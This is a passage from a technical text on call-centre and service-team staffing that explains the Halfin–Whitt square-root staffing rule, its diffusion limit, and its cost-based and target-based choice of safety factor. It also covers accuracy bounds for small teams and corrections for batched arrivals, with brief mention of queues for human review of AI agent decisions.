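Everything so far concerns long-run averages. Halfin and Whitt also described how the number of requests moves from moment to moment.

In the earlier example, the load is 100 and the team has 110 people. If ten requests are waiting, everyone is working, and the team completes 110 requests per handling time while 100 arrive. The number present therefore tends to fall by ten per handling time. If twenty are waiting, it still tends to fall by ten, because nobody is free to help. With ten people idle, 100 are working and completions balance arrivals. With twenty idle, only 90 are working, so the number present tends to rise by ten per handling time, and with thirty idle it tends to rise by twenty. In general, when the number present is below the team size, it tends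 to move toward the load at a rate proportional to its distance from the load, while above the team size it tends to fall at a constant rate, however long the queue becomes.

To compare teams of different sizes, let N(t) be the number of requests present, including those in progress, and define

$$X(t)=\frac{N(t)-s}{\sqrt s}.$$

When X is positive, X√s requests are waiting, and when X is negative, |X|√s people are idle. In a team of 100, ten requests are waiting if X = 1 and ten people are idle if X = −1.

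Measure time in handling times, so that τ = 1. When X = x is positive, requests arrive at rate R and leave at rate s, so the average rate of change of X is (R − s)/√s, which tends to −β. When x is negative, only s + x√s people are working, so the rate is (R − s − x√s)/√s, which tends to −β − x. The limiting drift is therefore

$$m(x)=\begin{cases}-\beta, & x>0,\\ -\beta-x, & x\le 0.\end{cases}$$

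The randomness comes from about s arrivals and s completions per handling time. Each moves X by 1/√s and so contributes 1/s to the variance, for a total of 2. As the team grows, the steps become more frequent and smaller, and the path approaches a continuous one, a diffusion process, which satisfies

$$dX(t)=m(X(t))\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW(t),$$

where W is standard Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. To measure time in minutes, divide both the drift and the variance by τ in minutes.

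Above zero, the Halfin–Whitt diffusion is Brownian motion with a constant downward drift, the usual approximation for a busy single-server queue. Below zero, it is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is Brownian motion with a spring-like pull and the usual approximation for an infinite-server system. Simulations in the Technion slides show convergence to this limit for β = 0.5, with teams of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people. The scaled paths all stay within about three units of zero, but the steps are obvious with ten people and become harder to see as the team grows, until the path looks like a continuous jagged line.

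Matching the drift and variance is a heuristic argument. The theorem is stronger: if the starting values of X converge in distribution, so does the whole random path. Halfin and Whitt proved this with a 1963 theorem of Stone, by which convergence of the drift and variance is enough, under some regularity conditions, for processes that move up or down one step at a time. Pang, Talreja and Whitt (2007), in *Martingale proofs of many-server heavy-traffic limits for Markovian queues*, reach the same limit by methods that extend more readily to complicated systems. Their theorem includes requesters who give up while waiting, and setting the rate of giving up to zero recovers the diffusion above.

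### What each half of the long-run distribution means

The diffusion spends a fixed share of time in each region over the long run. Its probability density p(x, t) follows a forward equation, which *Some Asymptotic Results for the Transient Distribution of the Halfin-Whitt Diffusion Process* (2013) writes separately for x above and below zero, with p and its slope matching at zero. In the steady state, the flow of probability past every point is zero, and the equation reduces to

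$$p'(x)=m(x)\,p(x).$$

Above zero, p′ = −βp, so the density is proportional to e^(−βx). Below zero, p′ = −(β + x)p, so it is proportional to φ(x + β). Joining the pieces at zero gives

$$p(x)=\begin{cases}K\varphi(\beta)\,e^{-\beta x}, & x>0,\\ K\varphi(x+\beta), & x\le 0,\end{cases}\qquad K=\frac{1}{\Phi(\beta)+\varphi(\beta)/\beta}.$$

The area above zero is Kφ(β)/β, which simplifies to g(β). The diffusion thus gives the same delay probability as the Erlang formulas.

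The right-hand half describes the queue, whose length is approximately exponential with mean √s/β when everyone is busy. For a load of 100 and a team of 110, that mean is about ten requests. The left-hand half describes idle people. It has the same shape as in the infinite-server model, a bell curve centred on the load with a standard deviation of about √R, but is cut off at the team size. In the example, ten people are idle on average, or about 13 when anyone is idle. So although the average queue is only about two requests, the team alternates between having a noticeable queue and having a noticeable number of free people.

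Convergence of the paths does not by itself guarantee that the long-run distributions converge too. The path theorem describes a very large team over a fixed period, while the long-run distribution describes a fixed team after a very long time. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues note that Halfin and Whitt proved the convergence of the long-run distributions separately.

β affects how soon the long-run distribution becomes a good description. Gamarnik and Goldberg showed that in large teams the difference from the steady state eventually shrinks like e^(−β²t/4), with t in handling times, for β up to about 1.86, which covers every case where at least 4% of requests wait. The difference shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every four handling times when β = 1 and every sixteen when β = 0.5. If requests take three minutes, those times are 12 and 48 minutes. A thin margin therefore slows a team's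 recovery from an unusual backlog, as well as making queues more common. Above 1.86 a different formula applies, because how fast the number of idle people settles also matters.

### Classical heavy traffic

The older theory of heavy traffic keeps the number of people fixed and raises the load towards that number. In *On Queues in Heavy Traffic* (1962), Kingman proved that for a single server, under fairly weak conditions, the wait multiplied by 1 − ρ tends to an exponential distribution. The wait therefore grows without limit, in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ). Kingman conjectured in 1965 that the exponential limit also holds for several servers, and Köllerström, in *Heavy traffic theory for queues with several servers. II*, extended a proof he had published in 1974.

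For the M/M/s model, the inverted Palm relation shows why every request waits in the limit as the load approaches s with s fixed. B tends to a positive number and 1 − ρ tends to zero, so 1/C tends to 1.

The table compares the two ways of reaching high utilization, using the exact Erlang C formula and a handling time of three minutes. The first team always has ten people, while the second grows with β fixed at 1.

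| Utilization | Ten people: delay probability | Ten people: mean wait | Growing team: people on duty | Growing team: delay probability | Growing team: mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 2 min | 90 | 24% | 4.8 s |
| 95% | 83% | 5 min | 380 | 23% | 2.2 s |
| 99% | 96% | 29 min | 9,900 | 22% | 0.4 s |

The fixed team reaches high utilization because its surplus falls from one person to a tenth of a person, while the growing team's surplus rises from 9 people to 99.

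The queues differ far less than the waits. At 99% utilization, an average of 95 requests wait for the team of ten and 22 for the team of 9,900, but the large team completes 55 requests a second while the small one completes one every 18 seconds. Hong (2025), in *An interpretable universal bound for multiserver queues via a leave-one-out technique*, proves that with Poisson arrivals the mean queue is at most 1/(1 − ρ) at any team size, for a broad class of handling times that includes the exponential. Mean queues are of order 1/(1 − ρ) in both regimes. The mean wait is the mean queue divided by the request rate, and this rate levels off for a fixed team as its queue grows, while in the Halfin–Whitt regime it grows faster than the queue.

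The classical heavy-traffic limit and the Halfin–Whitt limit also treat idle people differently. In classical heavy traffic, a team of ten can have at most ten people idle, which is negligible beside a queue of hundreds. The limit therefore describes only the queue, as a Brownian motion reflected at zero, and it appears only after time is sped up because the queue changes so slowly. In the Halfin–Whitt regime, the queue and the number of idle people are both of order √s, so the limit describes both, and it changes on the time scale of a single handling time. General handling times complicate this limit more than the classical one, which depends only on means and variances. A later section covers that problem.

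The difference in speed is large even at moderate sizes. At the rates Gamarnik and Goldberg give, the gap from steady state takes about 26 hours to shrink by a factor of e when a single person is 95% busy with one-minute calls, but only about 16 minutes when a hundred people are equally busy.

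## Choosing the safety factor from a service target or from costs

The limit theorem gives the delay probability and mean wait for any β, but the manager still has to choose β. Borst, Mandelbaum and Reiman describe two ways to do this in *Dimensioning Large Call Centers*. A manager can set a limit on waiting and find the smallest team that meets it, or assign a cost to waiting and find the team with the lowest total cost. According to Gans and colleagues, the first is more common in practice.

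### Meeting a service target

The simplest target limits the share of requests that wait at all. If that share may be at most ε, the manager solves g(β) = ε and rounds R + β√R up to a whole number. There is no simple formula for β, but a spreadsheet can find it quickly by trial and error. The equation does not contain R, so one short table of β for different values of ε works for teams of every size.

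| Largest share that may wait | β | People on duty for a load of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 106 |
| 20% | 1.06 | 111 |
| 10% | 1.42 | 115 |
| 5% | 1.74 | 118 |
| 1% | 2.37 | 124 |

If the load is 100 and at most one request in five may wait, the margin is 10.6 people, so the team needs 111. The exact Erlang C formula also gives 111. For the 5% and 1% targets, it gives one more person than the table. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues compared the two methods at several loads and found that they never differed by more than one person, whatever the target.

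Other targets allow short waits and limit only the share of requests that wait longer than some time T. The manager then sets the limit formula for that share equal to ε:

$$g(\beta)\,e^{-\beta\sqrt{R}\,T/\tau}=\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the load is again 100, the handling time is three minutes, and at most 20% of requests may wait longer than 20 seconds. Then √R T/τ is 10 × 20/180, or 1.11, and the solution is β = 0.64, so 107 people are needed. Under Erlang C, 17.6% of requests would wait longer than 20 seconds with 107 people, and 22.9% with 106.

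Accepting waits of up to 20 seconds therefore reduces the team from 111 people to 107, but 38% of requests then wait at least briefly. A limit on the mean wait works the same way, with g(β)τ/(β√R) in place of the share. For a mean wait of ten seconds at this load, β is 0.68 and the team again needs 107 people.

### Why a fixed wait limit gets easier as the team grows

Unlike the equation for the delay probability, the equation for long waits contains R, so a manager who solves it once and keeps the same β as the operation grows will provide much better service than the target requires. The next table applies the 20-second rule to larger loads, using the limit formulas without rounding.

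| Load | Extra people the rule requires | β | Share that waits at all | Extra people if β stays at 0.64 | Share over 20 s if β stays at 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 0.64 | 41% | 6.4 | 20% |
| 400 | 9.0 | 0.45 | 54% | 12.8 | 10% |
| 2,500 | 11.7 | 0.23 | 74% | 32 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 13.0 | 0.13 | 85% | 64 | 0.03% |

At a fixed β, waits shrink as a team grows, so a smaller share of delayed requests wait longer than 20 seconds. According to Gans and colleagues, if the load grows m-fold, the share of delayed requests that wait longer than the limit is raised to the power √m. At a load of 100, 49% of delayed requests wait longer than 20 seconds. At a load of 10,000, the share falls to 0.49 to the tenth power, or less than one in a thousand.

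The surplus s − R that the rule requires also has an upper limit. Even if every request had to wait, the share waiting longer than T would be e^(−(s−R)T/τ), which falls to ε when the surplus reaches (τ/T) ln(1/ε). For the 20-second rule that is 14.5 people, so under the M/M/s model a surplus of 15 meets the rule at any load.

At a load of 10,000, a team of 10,013 would save 51 people but be very fragile. If the load turned out 0.13% higher than forecast, the queue would grow without limit. Even with a perfect forecast, the rate that Gamarnik and Goldberg proved implies that the effects of an unusual backlog would take about twelve hours to shrink by a factor of e. As a team grows, a wait limit in seconds gradually moves it into the efficiency-driven regime, while a limit on the share of requests that have to wait keeps β and the character of the service the same.

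### Putting a price on waiting

The second procedure needs two prices. Let a be the cost of one person on duty for an hour, and q the cost of keeping one request waiting for an hour. By Little's law, the average number of requests waiting is CR/(s − R), where C is the delay probability. With s = R + β√R, the total cost per hour is

$$as+q\,\frac{CR}{s-R}=aR+\sqrt R\left(a\beta+\frac{qC}{\beta}\right).$$

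Sanders, Borst and colleagues (2015), in *Optimality gaps in asymptotic dimensioning of many-server systems*, describe the first term, aR, as the cost of the minimum capacity. The manager pays it under any plan. Only the part proportional to √R depends on β. Dividing the bracket by q and replacing C with its limit leaves a function to minimize:

$$\frac{a}{q}\,\beta+\frac{g(\beta)}{\beta}.$$

The first part rises with β and the second falls. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues note that the sum is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum. The load has dropped out again, so the best β depends only on the ratio of the two prices. As long as that ratio stays fixed, a growing team should keep β fixed, which keeps it in the Halfin–Whitt regime.

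Here are the results for three price ratios. The team sizes are for a load of 100, rounded to the nearest person, and the service figures come from Erlang C with a handling time of three minutes.

| a/q | Best β | People on duty | Utilization | Delay probability | Average number waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 103 | 97% | 68% | 22.7 | 41 s |
| 1 | 0.84 | 108 | 93% | 33% | 4.1 | 7 s |
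| 0.1 | 1.67 | 117 | 85% | 6% | 0.4 | 0.7 s |

An hour of waiting costs a tenth as much as an hour of staff time in the first row and ten times as much in the last. Minimizing the exact cost over whole numbers of staff gives the same three team sizes. Gans and colleagues use the inverse ratio, q/a, and their approximate formula gives β = 1.68 where q/a is 10.

### Why a hundredfold change in prices moves β so little

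From the first row to the last, the cost of waiting relative to the cost of staff rises a hundredfold, β rises about fivefold, and the team grows by 14%.

An extra person is worth paying for if they shorten the average queue by more than a/q requests. At a load of 100, the third person beyond the load shortens it by 16 requests, the eighth by 1.4, the ninth by slightly less than one, and the seventeenth by 0.11. If staff and waiting cost the same (a = q), the manager should therefore hire eight people beyond the load. If waiting becomes ten times as expensive, nine more are worth hiring. After that, the queue is so short that another person barely reduces it.

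When β is small, almost every request waits, the cost of the queue is roughly proportional to 1/β, and the best β is close to √(q/a). In that range, a hundredfold change in q/a would change the best β tenfold. When β is large, g(β) falls as fast as the tail of the bell curve, mainly because of the factor e^(−β²/2), so the best β grows only about as fast as √(ln(q/a)). The best β is 2.47 if an hour of waiting costs a hundred times as much as an hour of staff time, and 3.17 if it costs a thousand times as much.

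Few organisations know what a minute of waiting costs them, but a rough estimate of q is usually enough to determine β to within a few tenths. A later section covers the cost of keeping an AI agent waiting.

### What a wrong choice costs

The total cost also changes little near its minimum. With a = q and a load of 100, the best team has 108 people, and its pay and waiting costs together equal the hourly pay of 112.1 people. The total rises to 112.4 with a team of 110 and to 113.4 with a team of 106.

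Farther from the minimum, the cost curve is lopsided. A team with five people too many costs 1.8% more than the best team, while a team with five too few costs 12% more. Errors in the prices have a similarly lopsided effect. Suppose a manager assumes that a = q and puts 108 people on duty. If waiting costs ten times as much as assumed, the total is 23% above what the right team would have cost. If it costs a tenth as much, the excess is only 3%. When the cost of waiting is uncertain, it is safer to overestimate it.

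Borst, Mandelbaum and Reiman tested the rule numerically, and Gans and colleagues report that it rarely missed the optimal team size by more than one person, from very light traffic to very heavy. *Refining Square-Root Safety Staffing by Expanding Erlang C* later supplied theoretical support for the rule's accuracy at moderate sizes. Randhawa (2012) proved a stronger result for large systems in *Optimality Gap of Asymptotically-derived Prescriptions in Queueing Systems*. As the load grows, the difference in cost between the square-root team and the best possible team shrinks to zero, even though the total cost grows without limit.

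This is because the cost curve is nearly flat around the optimum. Randhawa's proof shows that missing the optimum by η people adds a cost roughly proportional to η²/√R, so a given error matters less in a larger operation. With a = q and a load of 10,000, having ten people too many or too few in a staff of more than 10,000 would add between 1.4 and 1.8 times the cost of one person.

### The price hidden in a target

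A service target implies a value of q/a, the cost of an hour of waiting relative to an hour of staff time. This is the value for which the target's β would be optimal. The target that at most 20% of requests wait gives β = 1.06, which is optimal if an hour of waiting costs 1.9 times as much as an hour of staff time. The 20-second rule at a load of 100 gives β = 0.64, which is optimal if an hour of waiting costs half as much as an hour of staff time.

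Working out this price is a useful check on a target chosen out of custom or because it was a round number. It also shows whether to reduce β when a larger team makes a wait limit easier to meet. At a load of 10,000, the 20-second rule requires a β of only 0.13, which would be optimal if an hour of waiting cost one fifty-ninth of an hour of staff time. But a minute of waiting costs the requester just as much when the team is larger. The manager should therefore keep β fixed as the load grows and let the service exceed the target, unless waits under 20 seconds do no harm.

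### When waiting is almost free

For requests that can wait, an hour of waiting might cost a hundredth as much as an hour of staff time. The best β is then close to √(1/100), or 0.1, and a load of 100 needs 101 people. On average, 88 requests would be in the queue, but with three-minute handling times the mean wait would be under three minutes. In this case the square-root formula gives much the same staffing level as the simpler rule of staffing just above the load.

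Long-run averages can be misleading when the margin is this thin. At β = 0.1, Gamarnik and Goldberg's rate implies that the effects of a backlog take 400 handling times, or 20 hours, to shrink by a factor of e. Most teams' shifts would end before then, so the order in which they work through the backlog, and when they finish it, may matter more to them than the average wait.

### When the harm is not proportional to the wait

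The cost formula gives every minute of waiting the same cost, but the second minute is often worse than the first. Randhawa considers costs proportional to a power p of each request's wait. When p is greater than 1, so that long waits are disproportionately costly, the best margin grows like R^(1/(p+1)), slower than √R. For example, if the cost grows with the square of the wait (p = 2), an eightfold load needs only twice the margin, while the square-root rule would give 2.8 times.

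Penalizing each wait by its square treats long waits more harshly, yet it justifies a thinner margin for a large team, because such a team has so few long waits. At a fixed β, each wait shrinks like 1/√R, so its square shrinks like 1/R. The request rate grows in proportion to R, so the total harm per hour stays level while the cost of the margin keeps rising.

This reasoning assumes that the harm from each request's wait is independent of the other requests. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models tasks that an AI system passes to human experts, instead uses a congestion cost that depends on the number of tasks present and may grow faster than that number. If it does, the effect on staffing is the opposite. At a fixed β the queue grows like √R, so a cost proportional to the square of the queue grows like R and overtakes the cost of the margin. The best β therefore rises slowly with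 scale. Before using either result, a manager needs to know whether ten requests that each wait one minute do more harm if they wait at the same time than if they wait at different times.

When p is less than 1, most of the harm from a wait comes in its first moments. Randhawa reports that the best margin then grows slightly faster than √R. In the extreme case, any delay, however short, causes the full harm.

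### When a wait would be catastrophic

If each delayed request may cause serious harm, the number of delayed requests matters, but a fixed β keeps only their share constant. With a load of 100 and three-minute handling times, 2,000 requests arrive an hour. Limiting delays to one an hour requires g(β) = 1/2,000, so β = 3.3. (The Erlang C formula gives 136 people here, two more than the limit formula.) At a load of 10,000, the same β would delay 100 requests an hour. Reducing that to one requires β = 4.4, or about 440 people beyond the load instead of 330.

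That increase adds only about 1% to the team. But no finite β brings the number of delays to zero, and such small probabilities depend entirely on the model's assumptions. A single burst of related requests, or a morning with a wrong forecast, could produce more delays than the formula predicts for a year.

If a single late answer could be disastrous, the system should not depend on getting an answer in time. Besanson makes this a formal requirement for AI agents. Every rule that sends a decision to a human must declare a reversibility window, the time within which the decision has to arrive, and the system refuses the action if the queue is too slow. Besanson calls escalation without such a bound "deferred autonomy" rather than human oversight. No finite team can guarantee a maximum wait under random arrivals, so the bound holds only because the refusal is automatic.

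With a safe default, the worst result of a wait is a refused action, so the manager can go back to an ordinary target for waits longer than T. With the ten-minute window from Besanson's purchase-order example, a load of 100 and three-minute handling times, a team of 101 would let about 3% of requests run out of time, and a team of 103 would reduce that to about one in 30,000, as long as the load stayed at 100. This assumes that refusal is harmless, which is true of most purchase orders but not of every action an AI agent might have to break off halfway.

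## How accurate the rule is for small teams

The Halfin–Whitt theorem describes teams that grow without limit, but many real teams have five, ten or fifty people. At those sizes, the limit formula noticeably underestimates delay. Still, the number of people it gives is usually right or one too few.

### Delay probability at finite sizes

β is 1 throughout the table, which gives a limit of 0.2234. The loads are fractional so that each team has exactly √R people beyond its load. The figures come from van Leeuwaarden and colleagues. The last three columns are explained below.

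| People on duty | Load | Exact delay probability | Lower bound | Upper bound | Limit plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.3820 | 0.3657 | 0.3944 | 0.4509 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.3333 | 0.3268 | 0.3394 | 0.3640 |
| 5 | 3.21 | 0.2910 | 0.2889 | 0.2933 | 0.3019 |
| 10 | 7.30 | 0.2703 | 0.2694 | 0.2714 | 0.2754 |
| 20 | 16.00 | 0.2561 | 0.2557 | 0.2566 | 0.2585 |
| 50 | 43.41 | 0.2438 | 0.2436 | 0.2440 | 0.2447 |
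| 100 | 90.49 | 0.2377 | 0.2376 | 0.2378 | 0.2381 |
| 200 | 186.35 | 0.2334 | 0.2334 | 0.2335 | 0.2337 |
| 1,000 | 968.87 | 0.2278 | 0.2278 | 0.2278 | 0.2279 |

The limit is 23% below the exact value for a team of five, 17% below for ten and 6% below for a hundred. In percentage points, the gap is 6.8 for a team of five, 3.3 for twenty, 2.0 for fifty and 1.0 for two hundred. Quadrupling the team size roughly halves this gap, so the error shrinks like 1/√s, the same rate as in the central limit theorem.

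The exact delay probability is above the limit for every β and every load, as it is throughout the table. *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula* (D'Auria, 2011) proves that it falls strictly towards the limit as the load grows with β fixed. The proof extends the Erlang C formula to fractional team sizes, writes 1/C as an average of the βth power of a random quantity, and shows that this quantity tends to be larger when the load is larger. D'Auria could not find a physical meaning for this quantity. The result depends on calculating the team from the load. If a manager starts with a team of s people and sets the load at s − β√s, the delay probability need not fall steadily as the team grows.

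### Where the error comes from

For the team of 110 in the proof, nearly all the error came from treating people who are 91% busy as if they were always busy. A smaller team is busy less of the time, so its error is larger. With five people and a load of 3.21, utilization is only 64%, although the limit for the blocking term, √s B, is still accurate to within 0.4%. Utilization falls short of 1 by about β/√R, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√R as the load R grows.

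The manager can remove part of this error by using (s − R)/√s instead of β in g, as Whitt did in 1992. For the team of five, this changes the estimate from 22% to 31%, compared with an exact value of 29%. For 110 people and a load of 100, it gives 24.2%, compared with an exact value of 23.7%.

With larger safety factors, the blocking term also adds error. The Poisson distribution has a longer upper tail than the bell curve, so very busy moments are more common than the bell curve predicts. At a load of 100, the Poisson probability of exactly 130 is 30% higher than the bell curve's value. A team of 130 has β = 3, for which the limit formula predicts that 0.15% of requests wait. The exact figure is 0.25%, which is only a tenth of a percentage point higher but means two-thirds more delayed requests than planned.

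A limit theorem alone guarantees nothing about a particular team. *Stein's method for steady-state diffusion approximations* (Braverman, Dai and Feng, 2015) gives a bound that applies to every M/M/s team with a load R of at least 1. The bound concerns the number of requests present, minus R and divided by √R. The distance between the long-run distribution of this scaled number and that of the matching diffusion is at most 205/√R. The diffusion's estimate of the average number present is therefore never off by more than 205 requests, however close the load comes to the team size.

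An error of 205 requests would be far too large for a team of five, but Braverman and colleagues say the constant is probably much larger than necessary. In the cases they computed, the error never exceeded 0.32 of a request, even with 500 people, a load of 499 and an average of 971 requests present. For five people and a load of 3, the error was 0.10. That is small compared with the average of 3.35 requests present, but only 0.35 of those are waiting, so the diffusion approximation underestimates the queue by more than a quarter.

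### Bounds and a correction

Much tighter bounds exist for the delay probability itself. They appear in the work of Janssen, van Leeuwaarden and Zwart, in *Refining square root staffing by expanding Erlang C*, the preprint of the paper cited earlier for its support of the rule at moderate sizes. The bounds use two relatives of β:

$$\alpha=\sqrt{-2s(1-\rho+\ln\rho)},\qquad \gamma=(1-\rho)\sqrt s,\qquad \gamma<\alpha<\beta.$$

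In the Stirling step of the theorem's proof, the exact exponent is −α²/2, and the limit is −β²/2. Keeping α preserves most of the accuracy. The bounds are

$$\left[\rho+\gamma\left(\frac{\Phi(\alpha)}{\varphi(\alpha)}+\frac{2}{3\sqrt s}+\frac{1}{\varphi(\alpha)(12s-1)}\right)\right]^{-1}\le C(s,R)\le\left[\rho+\gamma\left(\frac{\Phi(\alpha)}{\varphi(\alpha)}+\frac{2}{3\sqrt s}\right)\right]^{-1}.$$

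The upper and lower bounds on the delay probability hold for every load below the team size, even when the team is small. For ten people and β = 1, they put the probability between 26.9% and 27.1%. The gap between the bounds shrinks like 1/s, much faster than the error of the limiting approximation. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) adds that the bounds converge to the exact value uniformly in β, so one sufficiently large load gives a chosen accuracy for all safety factors.

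Janssen and colleagues also derived from the bounds a correction to the limit formula:

$$C(s,R)\approx g(\beta)+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt R}\left[g(\beta)\left(\frac12+\frac{\beta^2}{6}\right)-\frac{g(\beta)^2}{6}\right].$$

With β = 1, this is 0.2234 + 0.1406/√R. The approximation is poor for a single person, but within 4% of the exact value for five people and within 2% for ten. It overestimates the exact value in every case in the table, which is the safer error for a planner.

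### Why the headcount is nearly right

Managers usually want the delay probability so they can decide how many people to put on duty, and that decision depends on how much difference one more person makes.

When β is about 1 and the load is 10, the limit formula understates the delay probability by roughly 4 percentage points. Going from 13 people to 14 lowers that probability by 11 points, from 29% to 17%. At a load of 100, the formula is off by 1.4 points, and the 111th person lowers the probability by almost 4. In both cases, the error is as large as the effect of adding between a third and two-fifths of a person. Measured in people, the error does not grow with the team, because one more person raises β by 1/√R, so that person's effect on the probability shrinks at the same rate as the formula's error.

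Janssen and colleagues turned this observation into a refined staffing formula. If β solves g(β) = ε, where ε is the largest share of requests that may wait, their formula can be rearranged as

$$s=R+\beta\sqrt R+\frac{\beta^2\,(3+\beta^2-\varepsilon)}{6\,(1-\varepsilon+\beta^2)}.$$

The last term is the correction, in people. It does not contain the load, so a manager can look it up together with β.

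| Largest share that may wait | β | Correction (people) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 1.42 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 1.74 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 2.37 | 1.22 |
| 0.1% | 3.12 | 1.92 |
| 0.001% | 4.28 | 3.36 |

The correction stays below one person for any target of about 2% or more, which covers most ordinary service targets. Janssen and colleagues compared the square-root rule and the refined formula with the exact solution, before rounding, at loads from 1 to 1,000. The square-root rule was 0.51 to 0.56 of a person short for a 10% target, 1.6 to 1.9 people short for a 0.1% target, and 2.7 to 3.3 people short for a 0.001% target. The refined formula was always within one person of the exact solution, and within 0.06 of a person for the 10% target.

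The earlier finding that the rule is never off by more than one person does not extend to very strict targets. Counted in whole people, the lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology show the rule up to two short at a target of 0.1% and up to four short at one in a million. For a load of 10, a team of 26 would miss the one-in-a-million target, which takes 29. As a safeguard, Janssen and colleagues suggest adding n people when the target is 10⁻ⁿ, or one person for 10% and three for 0.1%. This adds slightly more people than necessary, but it needs no formula.

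The results are similar when the goal is to minimize the combined cost of staff and waiting. If an hour of waiting costs ten times as much as an hour of staff time, the rule gives a team about 0.3 of a person too small. If waiting costs a thousand times as much, the team is 1.2 to 1.5 people too small.

The cost formula is less accurate than these staffing levels suggest. According to Randhawa, its error can stay roughly constant as the load grows, even though the extra cost of following the rule shrinks to zero. This error is almost the same for neighbouring team sizes, so it barely affects which one looks cheapest. Janssen and colleagues proved that, before rounding, the extra cost with their refinement shrinks at least as fast as 1/√R, and Randhawa showed that the plain rule achieves this too. So for ordinary prices, there is little reason to refine a cost calculation.

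### Rounding

A team has a whole number of people, and for small teams rounding can matter more than the error in the formula. These are the possible teams for a load of 3, with a handling time of three minutes:

| People on duty | β | Utilization | Limit formula | Exact delay probability | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.58 | 75% | 45% | 51% | 92 s |
| 5 | 1.15 | 60% | 17% | 24% | 21 s |
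| 6 | 1.73 | 50% | 5% | 10% | 6 s |

With β = 1, the rule gives a staffing level of 4.73 people. Half of all requests wait with four people, and a quarter wait with five. With five people, the delay probability happens to be close to the limit of 22.3%, because rounding up adds about as much capacity as the limit formula leaves out.

That coincidence is not reliable. If at most 20% of requests may wait, the rule gives 4.84, which rounds up to five, but with five people 24% would wait. The refined formula gives 5.22, which rounds up to six, the correct number. Whether the plain rule misses a target depends on where its answer falls between two whole numbers. For a 10% target, its answer before rounding is a little over half a person too low, so rounding up leaves the team one person short at slightly more than half of all loads. Eindhoven's examples include a miss at a load of 10, where the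 rule gives 15 people and the target needs 16, but none at 20, 50, 100 or 200.

In this example, adding a sixth person increases the staff by 20% and cuts the share of requests that wait from 24% to 10%. No team size gives a figure in between, so a manager with a 20% target should first ask whether 24% would be acceptable. This decision matters much less at a load of 100, where one more person adds less than 1% to the staff and changes the share that wait by only a few points.

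### When to compute Erlang C directly

Zeltyn's recursion gives the exact answer for five people in five steps, and a spreadsheet can do the same for a thousand people in one column. A manager choosing a team for a specific load should therefore use the exact formula. It is especially important for teams of fewer than about 20 people, where each person changes the delay probability substantially, and for targets below about 5% at any team size. It is also the right choice if the delay probability itself will appear in a contract or safety case. The square-root rule is still a good starting point. The manager can compute C for the team it recommends, then add people one at a time until the target is met.

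The approximation is more useful when the load is not yet fixed, for example when planning how staff should grow over several years or deciding whether to merge two teams. It also helps when staffing is one part of a larger optimization, because a smooth formula is easier to handle than sums of factorials. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* builds its models on the bounds of Janssen and colleagues for this reason.

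Even an exact calculation gives inaccurate results if the load estimate is off. If five people are on duty for an expected load of 3 and the true load is 3.3, 32% of requests wait instead of the predicted 24%.

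## What happens when the model's assumptions are relaxed

The M/M/s model assumes that requests arrive independently and one at a time, that handling times are exponential, that everyone on duty is always available, and that all requests join one shared queue. Few real teams meet all of these conditions. Relaxing them usually changes the size of the margin or the length of the queue, but the margin still grows with the square root of the load R. The most important assumption, independence between requesters, is the exception. If a common cause makes many of them ask for help at once, a margin proportional to √R is too small, and the shortfall grows with the team.

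### Clustered arrivals

The infinite-server model gives the correction for clustered arrivals. With Poisson arrivals, the variance of the number of busy people in that model equals its mean, R. With other arrival patterns the variance is zR, where z, the peakedness, is the ratio of the variance to the mean. The standard deviation is then √(zR), and the staffing rule becomes

$$s=R+\beta\sqrt{zR}.$$

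This is one case of a more general rule that van Leeuwaarden and colleagues propose, in which capacity equals mean demand plus β times the standard deviation of demand.

Suppose that requests come in batches of five. The batches form a Poisson process with rate ν, and each request has its own exponential handling time. A request that arrived a time t ago is still in progress with probability q = e^(−t/τ). The number still in progress from its batch has mean 5q and mean square 5q + 20q², where the second term comes from the 20 ordered pairs of requests in the batch. Adding up the contributions of all past batches gives

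$$\text{mean}=\nu\int_0^\infty 5q\,dt=5\nu\tau,\qquad \text{variance}=\nu\int_0^\infty(5q+20q^2)\,dt=15\nu\tau.$$

So z = 3, and the margin has to be √3 (about 1.73) times as large. For a load of 100 and β = 1, it rises from 10 people to 17.3.

With exponential handling times, this correction restores the original delay probability in the Halfin–Whitt limit, because dividing the new diffusion by √z gives the old one. The table uses the limit formulas with a load of 100 and a handling time of three minutes.

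| | Single requests, margin 10 | Batches of five, margin 10 | Batches of five, margin 17.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time everyone is busy | 22% | 45% | 22% |
| Average number waiting | 2.2 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| Mean wait | 4 s | 24 s | 7 s |

If the manager ignores the batches, the mean wait is six times as long as planned. The larger margin corrects the delay probability but only part of the wait, because batches still make the queue longer when one forms. A batch can also arrive when only two or three people are free, so some of its requests start and the rest wait. With the larger margin, this happens to roughly 6% of batches, in addition to the 22% that arrive when everyone is busy.

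The distribution of handling times now affects the margin, unlike with single Poisson requests. If all five requests in a batch take the same amount of time, they start and finish together and z is 5. Variable batch sizes also raise z. A geometric distribution with a mean of five gives z = 5 even with exponential handling times. Evenly spaced single requests have a z of about one half, so they need a margin about 30% smaller than the usual rule gives.

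A manager can estimate z from a log of arrival and handling times, using periods when the average arrival rate is steady. The manager counts how many requests would be in progress at each moment if work on each had started on arrival, then divides the variance of that count by its mean. If the rate varies over the day, the manager can replace R in the staffing rule with R(t), the mean number of people who would be busy at time t in the infinite-server model.

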